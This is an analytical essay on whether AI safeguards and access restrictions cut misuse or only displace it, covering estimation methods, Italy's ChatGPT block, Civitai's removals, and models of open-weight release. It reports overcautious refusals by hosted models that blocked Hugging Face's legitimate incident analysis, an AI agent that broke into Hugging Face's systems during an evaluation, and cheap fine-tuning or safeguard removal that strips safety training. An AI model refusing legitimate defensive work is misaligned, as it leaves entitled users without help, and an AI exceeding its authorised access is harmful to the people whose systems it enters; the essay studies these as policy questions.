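Assumptions about who is harder to trace depend on the kind of user. A casual misuser who gets bored and a determined one who sets up a private machine both stop being observable. Analysing the two groups separately would allow a different assumption for each.

Investigators could test their detection rate by asking volunteers to switch to various alternatives, without telling the tracers, and seeing how many are found. If the tracers find between a third and a half of the volunteers, the 200 users they traced represent between 400 and 600 who moved. The volunteers would have to take as much care to hide as real misusers do, which is difficult to arrange.

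Comparing two separate searches can also give an estimate, as when biologists count animals. Suppose one search finds 120 of the users who moved and another finds 100, with 20 people in both, making up the 200 in the example. The second search therefore found one in six of the people from the first. If it was equally likely to find anyone else who moved, its 100 people are a sixth of the total, so 600 moved and D is 60%. The estimate is too low if careless people tend to turn up in both searches. It also misses people whom neither search could find, such as those running a model on their own computer.

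Dropping the simplifications changes the range again. If 80 of the 200 people found elsewhere already used those alternatives and did not use them more after the closure, then the closure displaced only 120 of the people who were traced, and the range becomes 12% to 62%. If instead everyone who moved doubled their use, the original range would become 40% to 140%. The range also changes if one person held several of the closed accounts, as happened in Anthropic's investigations.

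### Surveys that protect the respondent

Asking people is the most direct way to learn what they do after a refusal, but few will admit to something embarrassing or illegal. Survey researchers get around this by adding random noise to the answers. For example, a survey might ask, "After a chatbot refused a request, did you take it to an uncensored model?" Each respondent rolls a die in private, then answers yes if they roll a 1, no if they roll a 6, and truthfully otherwise. Nobody who sees a yes can tell whether the die produced it.

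The researcher can still recover the overall share. One sixth of respondents say yes because of the die and two thirds answer honestly, so:

share answering yes = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share

If 30% say yes, the true share is 20%. The protection makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

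This works for common behaviour, such as looking elsewhere after an unnecessary refusal, but it would be almost useless for rare and serious misuse. The survey would need about 1.2 million respondents to estimate a share close to zero to within a tenth of a percentage point. Determined misusers may also refuse to take part or lie despite the protection. And respondents can only report what they did, so the survey would still need a way to establish what they would have done without the refusal.

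### Introducing safeguards in stages

A provider can create that comparison by introducing a safeguard in some places before others, in random order. Suppose a new filter starts in one randomly chosen group of regions in March and in a similar group in June. Until June, the later group shows what would have happened without the filter. These invented figures are weekly requests of the kind that the filter blocks:

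| | Before March | April and May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, regions with the filter | 5,000 | 3,900 | −1,100 |
| Hosted model, regions without it | 5,000 | 4,900 | −100 |
| Visible alternatives, regions with the filter | 2,000 | 2,350 | +350 |
| Visible alternatives, regions without it | 2,000 | 2,200 | +200 |

In the regions without the filter, hosted use fell by 100 and alternative use rose by 200, perhaps because a good open-weight model had just come out. Subtracting those changes from the changes in the regions with the filter leaves a fall of 1,000 and a rise of 150, so D is 0.15 for the alternatives that researchers can see. A before-and-after comparison in the regions with the filter would have given 350/1,100, or about 0.32, because it would include moves that would have happened anyway.

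Use on private computers is missing from both groups, so the full D is probably higher. The comparison also ends in June, too early to count users who take months to move. It is not valid if people use a VPN to appear to be in a region without the filter, or if news of the filter leads users in other regions to look for alternatives.

Delaying a safeguard that might prevent a mass-casualty attack is hard to justify. But providers often introduce changes gradually anyway, and for a filter on something like scam scripts, randomizing the order of the rollout would add little risk.

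### Linking data from providers and repositories

Hosted providers don't have figures for the use of alternatives. Rival services have counts of the requests they receive, and repositories have data on which files people download and when. Bollinger and colleagues recommend that infrastructure companies share data with independent monitors to help detect runaway AI systems, and a similar arrangement could show which alternatives users move to.

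A provider and a repository could compare scrambled versions of the email addresses on closed accounts and report only how many match. That count would show how many of the 1,000 users later downloaded a modified model, without giving researchers any names. Some of them might have downloaded one anyway, so the same comparison on accounts the provider had not closed would show how many downloads to expect without a closure.

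Such matching could raise the lower end of the range for D but would rarely reduce the upper end. A person who appears on no list may have stopped, used a different email address or got a copy from a friend. Sokhansanj points out that copies uploaded by third parties often require no login, even where the original developer requires one, so many downloads have no account to match. Requiring a login for every download would give better data, but some people would move to sites that don't require one.

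The loss of privacy would also affect some people with legitimate reasons for downloading a modified model. Repositories could avoid much of that loss by publishing weekly totals of modified-model downloads by country, after removing repeat downloads from the same address. Researchers could then compare the totals with the dates when providers introduced new safeguards, without anyone handing over a list of users.

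## What users did when access was restricted or refused

A restriction that arrives without warning can give researchers some of the evidence they would get from a staged rollout. People have no time to adjust beforehand, so researchers can compare the days before it with the days after, ideally alongside a similar group that kept its access. Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT comes closest to this design. When the image-model site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, researchers could count the files that survived but had no comparison group. In 2026, hosted models refused to help a company that was under attack, and the evidence from that case is a detailed account of a single user.

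### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, which began the next day. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for its large-scale collection of personal data to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for the effect among 8,193 software developers on GitHub, 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They recorded whether each developer published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download, on each day. They measured how this changed in Italy between the Monday and Tuesday before the ban and the Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracted the change in Austria and France over the same days.

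The study's headline result is that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. This result covers only releases by developers whose profile named a company or other organisation. On an average day, about 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The data included roughly 960 such developers in Italy, so the 50% drop means about 12 fewer people published a release each day. The margin of error is wide, and the true drop could be anywhere from about 9% to 91%.

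These developers' total activity did not change measurably, and developers with no listed organisation showed no effect. Of the 16 estimates of the ban's effect in the main results, one is statistically significant at the 5% level, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were bypassing the block, using data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a connection appear to come from another country, were 52 points above that estimate on a 0-to-100 index. Over the week they averaged 21 points above it. The number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to the Tor anonymity network that are harder to block, rose by just under 10%. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed.

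The 2023 paper explained these findings by suggesting that developers lost two days to finding a way round the ban and then carried on as before. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same authors, replaces that version and contradicts much of its account. It covers more than 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison, and uses broader measures of output over four working days on each side of the ban. It found no systematic effect on the output of experienced developers (those who had opened their GitHub accounts before 2017), although they may have resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

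Without ChatGPT, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on GitHub in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. One explanation is that ChatGPT's code in early 2023 often contained mistakes that novices struggled to spot. The paper also does not rule out that ChatGPT was a distraction.

The revision matters here because the recovery in output had looked like evidence that developers had bypassed the ban. If developers work just as well without ChatGPT, we can't tell from normal output whether they got round the ban, switched to another tool or gave up on AI for a month. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard all remained available in Italy. A developer's move from ChatGPT to Copilot would count as displacement, but it would not appear in GitHub's public activity records.

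The searches and the Tor figures are decent evidence that some people tried to regain access, though a search shows only interest, and the study had no daily data on actual VPN use. Many employers also prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices.

More importantly, a VPN leads back to the same hosted model. OpenAI could still refuse these users' requests, read their conversations and close their accounts, so the bypass left OpenAI's own safeguards in place. A developer who reconnects after a day has barely reduced their use of the hosted model, so the decrease in hosted use, which is the denominator of D, is almost zero. Yet the ban was meant to stop OpenAI from collecting personal data, and for that developer it failed. Because a VPN doesn't change which requests the model is trained to refuse, the Italian case is a poor guide to what people do when the model refuses them.

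### Civitai removes models of real people

Civitai is a site where people share models that generate images. Most are adapters, small files that make a larger open-weight model produce a particular style, character or face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted over 34,000 models built to produce images of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 analyzed more closely, 96% depicted women. Civitai already prohibited sexually explicit images of real people, but many of the models' descriptions suggested they were intended for making such images.

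A separate count was similar. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on 221,304 Civitai adapters up to January 2025 and found that about 15%, or roughly 33,000, were designed to replicate particular individuals.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would remove models of real people after a short notice period. Its users had expected this and were already organising on Discord to save the models. They downloaded them from Civitai and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, and some used software to transfer them in batches. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, its reporter found the re-uploaded models by looking up entries from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models on an index site that those users had built.

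The 5,000 re-uploads equal about 15% of the 34,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, or about 10% of the 50,000 or more that Civitai deleted, according to 404 Media. New uploads in the months before the ban and a wider definition of a model of a real person may each explain part of the gap between the two totals. The 5,000 is a minimum, because hundreds of people were still finding and uploading models when the article came out.

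Either percentage measures the share of models that survived, and the share of use that survived could be much higher. Archivists probably saved the models they knew and wanted, and popular models had more people who might save them. If the 5,000 saved models had accounted for 80% of downloads, they could still meet 80% of the old demand even though 85% of the models were gone. The ban also didn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. Anyone who wanted a missing model could also make a new one. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this takes as few as 20 images, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

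But use could also have fallen by more than 85%. The archivists gave the copies generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face does not find them. A visitor has to know about the separate index, look up the model there and follow a link. People who used to type a name into Civitai's search box may give up.

Counting images would measure use better than counting files. Wagner and Cetinic collected records of more than 40 million images posted on Civitai, including which models and adapters had produced them. A researcher could use those records to work out how often people used a given adapter before the ban, at least for images they published. No similar records exist for the copies on Hugging Face.

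Civitai is also a repository, so these users were not leaving a hosted model. Civitai already could not monitor what people made with these adapters on their own computers, so their move to Hugging Face did not reduce monitoring. The case does show that a single repository can achieve little when a larger one accepts the same files. Hugging Face's content policy banned sexual content created without explicit consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and the company did not respond to 404 Media's questions.

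### Copies made before anyone has to leave

Civitai had also introduced stricter content rules on 23 April 2025, before its May ban. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found a sharp response on the following day. They collected 23,947 image models from eight sites, all advertised for purposes that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts. About three quarters of the models produce sexual content, more than a third infringe intellectual property, and only 935 imitate real people.

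The largest monthly spike in new models in the data came in April 2025. About 62% of that month's new models were on CivArchive, a site that lists models from elsewhere and has no published content policy. Nearly four fifths of these CivArchive models arrived on 24 April, all originally from Civitai.

Wang and colleagues call the 24 April surge on CivArchive a mass migration and suggest that the policy change influenced where developers chose to publish. Their figures suggest something more like a backup. Civitai gained almost as many new models of this kind in May (446) as in April (451), so the people making them mostly stayed. CivArchive also gets all its listings from other sites, which means a few people importing in bulk could have caused the surge without any decision by the developers.

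Other data in the study also suggest that a small group does most of the copying. CivArchive relies on Hugging Face to store many of its files, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 424 accounts. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files. Safeguard removal follows the same pattern, with one capable person doing the work and everyone else downloading the result. A policy can therefore change how most users behave but barely reduce the supply.

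Of the models that Wang and colleagues could still find, 11.99% had been banned from their original sites but remained accessible through archiving of this kind. This figure is not comparable with the 15% from Civitai's May ban, which is the share of models existing before the ban that later reappeared. The 11.99% leaves out banned models that nobody saved, so it could be high even if bans removed most of the models they targeted.

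The study also reports download counts, which approximate use but don't establish whether people followed the models to the archive. Models on CivArchive had an average of 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai, which is consistent with such a move. But CivArchive often lists several sources for the same model and sends visitors to files on other sites, so its totals may include downloads from before the model was archived.

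### Hosted models refuse a company under attack

Hugging Face, which took in the copies from Civitai in 2025, was looking for an alternative itself a year later. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of its systems, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To find out what the agent had done, the security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, which contained real attack commands and malicious code.

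The team first sent this material to leading hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers and used it to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys in hours, work that usually takes days.

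The Hugging Face case gives the clearest evidence here that refusals caused a user to switch. The team tried hosted models first, was refused, and then moved the same task to a model it ran itself, whereas Italian developers had several possible reasons for what they did. All of the blocked work reached the alternative, so D for this one user was 1. Running its own model also meant that no stolen credentials left the team's systems, but the team describes this as a benefit it found afterwards rather than the reason for switching.

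It also did not need a modified model. Hugging Face names the ordinary release of GLM-5.2 and mentions no change to its safeguards. This fits AISI's finding that refusals hardly hindered its tests of Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks. For this kind of work, the difference between a hosted model and an open-weight one is often the provider's filters.

Hugging Face was defending itself, so the safeguard prevented no harm in this case, and the team's switch to another model did not move any harm elsewhere. The safeguard's only effect was to delay the team before it switched, and Hugging Face does not say for how long. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". He runs a business built on open models and has opposed restrictions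 on them before. In its own disclosure, the company is more careful and says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. The Hugging Face incident involved only one, unusually well-equipped defender, and Sacks's conclusion would follow if everyone the filters turned away could do the same. The incident also doesn't show how many attackers those filters stopped. Commey recommends measuring how well a safeguard deters misuse separately from how much it hinders legitimate users, and this incident is evidence only of the hindrance.

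For legitimate users, low displacement can be worse than high displacement. Hugging Face had servers, a capable model and staff who work with open-weight models every day. A hospital or small manufacturer in the same position might have none of these, and would go without help while the attack continued. Its refused requests would contribute to a low D, which would be a sign of success if the users were misusers. The security training organisation SANS relays advice to test a cyber-capable open-weight model before an incident. If many companies follow it, switching will become easier for defenders, and more of them will respond to refusals by moving to models the provider can't monitor.

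The incident also shows that guesses about an attacker's route can be wrong even when the victim has a full log of the attacker's actions. In its first account, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI (2026) has since said that the intruder was its own models, during an evaluation, so neither guess was right.

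### Misusers who stay

Providers' investigations in 2026 suggest that many misusers prefer to stay on hosted models even after being restricted or refused. In Anthropic's biological cases, the operator of one banned platform was using Claude again within days, and a researcher switched to two of the weakest models when the stronger ones blocked the work. Both could have downloaded an open-weight model instead. The accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity were also active when capable models without effective safeguards were already free to download.

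The trade in stolen access also suggests that some users prefer hosted models to modified ones. Jet Night charges $60 a month for a hosted model that still refuses some requests, while a modified model is free to download. Its buyers evidently value better answers and convenience at least $60 a month more than freedom from refusals. However, some may only want a discount on an ordinary subscription and have no use for a modified model.

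Misusers may also stay with a hosted model for reasons other than the capability lag of open-weight models. They may be able to phrase their requests to look innocent, or they may expect to open new accounts faster than the provider can close them. Closing an account then delays them and costs them some money, and it gives the provider another chance to detect them. This is better for the provider than if they moved elsewhere, because their requests still pass through its filters.

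Researchers can't calculate a displacement rate from these investigations, because a provider can only find the people who stay. For example, 90 misusers would remain on a hosted model after a crackdown if 10 out of 100 left, or if 910 out of 1,000 left. A provider that caught all 90 would publish the same report in either case, although the share that left would be 10% in the first and 91% in the second.

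Reports about modified models have the opposite bias, since they cover only people who left a hosted model or never used one. Still, the providers' evidence shows that some determined misusers do not leave at the first refusal.

The table sets the cost of the alternative in each case beside the displacement that researchers or the people involved observed.

| Case | Restriction | Cost of the alternative | Displacement seen |
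|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, April 2023 | The authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide | A VPN or Tor, which many employers prohibit; other AI tools remained open | More VPN searches and Tor bridge use, leading back to ChatGPT; switches to other tools unknown |
| Civitai, April 2025 | Stricter content rules | Almost none for users, because a few hundred accounts stored many of the copies | A surge of copies on CivArchive the next day; new models on Civitai almost unchanged |
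| Civitai, May 2025 | Removal of models of real people | No money, but users had to know about a separate index | At least 10% to 15% of the models reappeared on Hugging Face; change in use unknown |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hosted models refused to analyse attack logs | Own servers and skilled staff | All the refused work moved to GLM-5.2, for one legitimate user |
| Misusers of Claude, 2025–2026 | Filters and closed accounts | Often lower for a new account or a weaker hosted model than for leaving | Some returned or stayed; number who left unknown |

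## Does restriction reduce risk or move it?

In most of those cases some users got round the restriction, but nobody measured whether total harm fell. In April 2026 Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued that restricting open-weight models can move risk out of sight instead of reducing it. A few months later Commey published a mathematical model of a closely related question, in which the answer depends on whom a restriction delays and for how long.

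### The argument that restriction moves risk

Gomes is concerned with limits on open-weight models themselves, such as a ban on releasing or using them, rather than with filters on hosted models. The reasoning is similar in both cases. Step by step, it goes:

1. People whose access is restricted can get a substitute.
2. The substitute is good enough for what they want to do.
3. Fewer people can see what they do with it.
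4. Restriction therefore reduces visibility more than it reduces risk.

Gomes has good evidence that substitutes appear when access is restricted. DeepSeek trained its R1 model while the United States was restricting chip exports to China. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models.

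But people who smuggle data-centre chips have money and a strong motive, so their success is little evidence about Ana, who gave up after one refusal. Many substitutes also exist only because a developer outside the restriction chose to release them. If every developer able to build a model like R1 had kept its weights private, there would have been nothing to download. The first premise is therefore strong against a restriction by one company or country and weaker against one that covers all the leading developers. Gomes is probably right to focus mostly on the first kind, since the second would require at least the US and Chinese governments to agree.

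He also compares model weights to encryption software, which the US government tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. Both are files that anyone can copy. But a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, while training a leading AI model takes a very large amount of computing power. The comparison therefore works for weights that are already public, but much less well for unreleased ones.

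Whether the substitutes are good enough depends on the task. Gomes cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A substitute for GPT-3.5 is therefore almost free, but someone who needs the capabilities of the newest hosted models won't find them in an open-weight model, because of the capability lag. The best open-weight models are also hard to run. Commey notes that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its developer recommends at least 64 AI accelerators (specialised chips) to run it. Someone who can download such a model may still be able to use it only through a hosting company.

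Gomes has another reason to think that restricting open weights is misdirected, which is that hosted models can lose their safeguards too. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and in an experiment by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at a cost of less than $0.20. But a provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and withdraw the altered model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses a similar attack on a hosted model and points out that the damage is irreversible only when the weights are public.

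The third premise, that people become harder to see, is convincing for safeguards on hosted models, but much less so for the restriction Gomes discusses. People who run open-weight models on their own computers are already invisible, and a ban that drove some of them to a hosted service would make them easier to monitor. One harm he expects from restriction is deeper dependence on foreign cloud providers. This may well be bad for a country's independence, but those providers can see activity that nobody can see when people run models on their own computers.

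A restriction can clearly be worth having even if it reduces visibility by more than risk, as Gomes says it does. Suppose a hosted model turns away 1,000 equally harmful misusers. 900 give up, and 100 move to private computers, where each does as much harm as before. The provider used to see all of the misuse and now sees none of what remains, but harm has fallen by 90%. Restriction fails only if most of the harm moves or if each use becomes much more harmful once it is unmonitored. Gomes doesn't estimate how much harm moves or how much more harmful each use becomes.

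He accepts that access limits, licences and export controls can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities. He says only that displacement may offset the gain where users have no supervised alternative, which is much easier to defend than the claim that restriction never works.

### What Gomes would do instead

Gomes compares three scenarios. In the first, a government restricts access and provides no alternative, so demand moves to informal tools, offshore providers and smuggled hardware. In the second, it combines the restriction with supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. More people stay where someone can audit their use, although those who want to avoid oversight still leave. In the third, which he prefers, weights circulate freely and the chips that run them enforce certain rules or verify compliance with them.

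The second scenario is the most plausible of the three in the near term because it addresses why people leave. A hospital that moves to an open-weight model over price might accept a monitored service if it were cheap enough, but a fraudster would not, so the scheme would mostly retain legitimate users. This would still help monitoring somewhat, since misusers would have fewer ordinary users to hide among, but it would do little to reduce D among determined misusers.

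The third depends on hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what it is running, but chips already in use lack it and would keep working for years. Gomes criticises European rules because safeguard removal takes too little computing to fall under them. His own first rule for chips would log only training runs above a size threshold, so it would also miss safeguard removal unless the threshold were extremely low.

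### Whom a restriction delays

Gomes treats the people affected by a restriction largely as one group, while Commey divides them into three. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, can also look for one, but they often have less money and have to stay within the law. Opportunistic misusers, the casual misusers of earlier sections, use whatever is easy to get.

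A developer that already has a dangerous but useful model chooses among four policies:

- controlled access, through a hosted service or to approved users;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later;
- open weights with default safeguards;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

In Commey's model of controlled access, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random delay. Adversaries find one at rate λ_S and defenders at rate λ_D, and the average wait is 1 divided by the rate. Each rate combines every route a group has, including theft, resold access and another developer's release. In the baseline, λ_S is 0.95 a year and λ_D is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

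Early access matters more than late access, so the model applies a discount rate, ρ, of 0.35 a year. Access a year from now then counts for about 70% as much as access today. The total discounted time for which a group can expect to have a substitute is:

A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

For adversaries this is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or 2.088 discounted years. For defenders it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or 1.905. Withholding the model therefore gives adversaries an advantage of about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months. Whichever group finds substitutes faster has the advantage, so adversaries have it exactly when λ_S is larger than λ_D.

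A policymaker may prefer to know how much difference a release would make by a given date. If a group has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year anyway, releasing the model raises its chance of having the capability from 61% to 100%, a gain of 0.39. In general the gain after t years is e^(−λt), multiplied by how useful the model is to that group. With usefulness set to 1 for everyone, the gains after one year are:

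| Group | Rate | Chance of a substitute within a year | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual misusers with no substitute | Near 0 | Near 0 | Nearly 1 |

Between the first two groups, release favours defenders, because more of them would otherwise have gone without. The margin is small and easily reversed. In Commey's own baseline, the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries than to defenders, and the gains become 0.43 and 0.47. In another of his examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, so they gain more from release (0.68) than defenders do (0.61).

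### Why casual misusers keep the case for restriction alive

Casual misusers gain the most from release because they would have had nothing without it. Suppose each unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in adversaries' hands. Release then produces 0.50 of benefit and 0.39 of harm, a net benefit of 0.11 before counting casual misuse. Casual misusers gain nearly a full unit, so release does more good than harm only if a unit does less than about a ninth as much harm in their hands as in adversaries' hands. This calculation excludes any losses that become permanent because nobody can recall the weights.

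Casual misusers may well be much less dangerous than sophisticated adversaries when the task is hard, since they lack the skill to use what they get. But there are probably many more of them, and a model that supplies the missing skill would make them more dangerous. The argument that "the bad guys will get it anyway" is about sophisticated adversaries. Even if it is entirely correct about them, casual misusers can still be a good reason to withhold a model.

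However, the figure of nearly 1 holds only if the assumption behind it does. The assumption doesn't fit scam scripts, because casual misusers can already download free modified models that write them, so withholding one more changes very little. It fits a new capability only while no open-weight model has it. If another developer releases a comparable model after six months, and casual misusers can run it, the gain from the original release is close to zero by the end of the year.

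Such a release would reach all three groups at once, which Commey's model can't represent because it assumes each group finds its substitute independently. The baseline waits of 13 and 17 months are also longer than the capability lag that AISI measured for hacking, though Commey warns against inferring one from the other, since an actor may need a long time to put a newly released model to use. Still, if most substitutes come from other developers' releases, one company's restriction delays all three groups by roughly the same few months, and the difference between λ_S and λ_D matters less than it does in the model.

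### When faster adversaries tip the balance

Commey also works out how fast adversaries would have to be for release to become the better policy. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, take the case in which adversaries never find a substitute and measure how far controlled access is ahead of release. Divide this lead by all the harm that adversaries could do if they had the model from the start, and call the result θ. Release becomes better once λ_S exceeds:

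λ_S* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.75, the threshold is 1.05, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 11 months on average. With θ at 0.9, the threshold rises to 3.15, and release is better only if the average wait is under four months. If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, because casual misuse and irreversible losses outweigh the benefits of release even if adversaries get a substitute immediately. In that case, restriction would be the better policy even if Gomes's first premise were completely true of adversaries.

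At the opposite extreme, a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding this one takes nothing away from that state and may deprive defenders of a tool. Under Commey's formula, safeguarded release is then the better choice if the gains to defenders and ordinary users exceed the added casual misuse and the permanent losses. Restrictions affect states with their own frontier models least, yet a government that points to such a state to justify a restriction is basing its case on that group.

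### Safeguards that skilled users can remove

In Commey's model, refusals can be worth including in an open-weight model even if anyone with the skill can remove them. They do nothing to stop sophisticated adversaries, but they deter some casual misusers. They also slow defenders down when they block harmless security questions.

In the simplified version of the model, the yearly gain from including safeguards is the casual misuse they deter, minus the defensive work they impede and any other benefits they reduce. In the baseline, Commey assumes casual misuse of 0.62 a year, of which safeguards deter 62%, or 0.38. Commey also assumes that safeguards reduce defensive capability, valued at 1.50, by 13%. If each unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm, this loss is 0.20. Ordinary users lose another 0.06. The net gain is about 0.13 a year, so the safeguards are worth including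 even though any adversary can remove them.

With the same numbers, and leaving out permanent losses, safeguards would need to deter about 41% of casual misuse to break even. Nobody has measured the real share. It was probably higher before ready-made modified models became common, but safeguards still deter people who don't know to look for them, or who use whichever version their software installs by default.

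So the deterrent effect depends heavily on what distributors make easy to install. It could also decline as more people learn that modified versions exist, but Commey's model holds it constant.

### When a head start for defenders works

The defender-first window is meant to help defenders without helping casual misusers at the same time. Selected defenders receive the model and find and fix weaknesses before the public gets the weights. Software companies do something similar when they ask researchers to keep a newly found flaw secret until a fix is ready.

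Getting the model early doesn't protect anyone by itself. A hospital is safer only after someone has found the flaw in its software, written a fix, tested it and installed it. Commey therefore counts a window as successful if defenders finish this work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability is:

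P = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S) × τ))

The baseline sets μ at 2.5 a year, which means the average deployment takes about five months. A three-month window succeeds 42% of the time, a six-month window 60% and a one-year window 70%. Extending the window indefinitely raises the figure only to 72%, because adversaries find a substitute first in the remaining cases.

Slow defenders get little from a window of any length. When deployment takes two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year window and an unlimited one both succeed 11% of the time. A window's length is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it offers. Commey suggests tying the release date to results, such as tested patches and the number of systems covered.

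Defenders outside the selected group also have to wait. In the baseline, a window reaches 48% as much of the defensive community as open release does. A large software company is likely to be selected, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may not be. Selecting more defenders would help but would make a leak more likely, and the model doesn't account for leaks.

There is little real evidence on how quickly defenders can act. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-assisted findings of software vulnerabilities to government and infrastructure operators. According to Commey, the White House said that the programme has begun to receive and prioritise findings, but gave no figures for how long repairs take. Such figures would be the first real evidence for μ.

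### What the simulations can and cannot show

Commey compares all four policies using a fuller version of the model, in which harm rises faster as adversaries get further ahead of defenders. He scores each policy at the baseline, then again at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly across ranges he chose. The inputs include the substitution rates, the amount of casual misuse and the speed of defenders.

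| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of the 2,048 points where it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At the baseline, the window wins narrowly, with a length of 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum. Commey says not to treat this length as a recommendation. But across the 2,048 points of the wider test, safeguarded release wins most often, and 118 of the window's 642 wins are by less than 0.01, which is practically a tie.

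None of the inputs comes from data. Safeguarded release is the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations that one researcher chose to test, which doesn't mean it has a 43.6% chance of being the best policy. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the casual misuse range and 38.2% in the highest, so its overall share would have been larger if he had tested more combinations with high casual misuse.

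Commey demonstrates the problem by changing the ranges. With narrow ranges, controlled access wins at 7.7% of the points. With wide ranges, it wins at 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. Only the ranges differ between these two results, so a single share quoted in support of a policy mostly reflects the choice of ranges.

The patterns within the simulations are more useful than the totals. Controlled access wins about half as often when adversaries find substitutes quickly as when they find them slowly (12.9% compared with 25.3%). This supports Gomes, but casual misuse has a larger effect in the other direction. Controlled access also wins less often as the value placed on the ordinary benefits of release rises, falling from 31.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of that value's range to 6.5% in the highest. Two people could therefore agree on everything about displacement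 and still disagree about release because one cares more about cheap, private AI.

### Who takes which position

The dispute became public in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published the *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* letter, asking policymakers to avoid early restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A few days later the trade site PPC Land counted 77, including OpenAI and Google.

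The security argument in the letter, which Microsoft hosts on its website, is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The signatories add that open models let many people find and fix weaknesses, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In Commey's terms, they claim that λ_S is high, λ_D is low and wide participation makes defence much more productive. Each claim could be true, but the signatories give no figures. More importantly, they do not discuss casual misusers, who would become attackers only because a capable model was free to download.

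Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. David Sacks wrote that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", PPC Land reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on the company's website on 27 July. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated such a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

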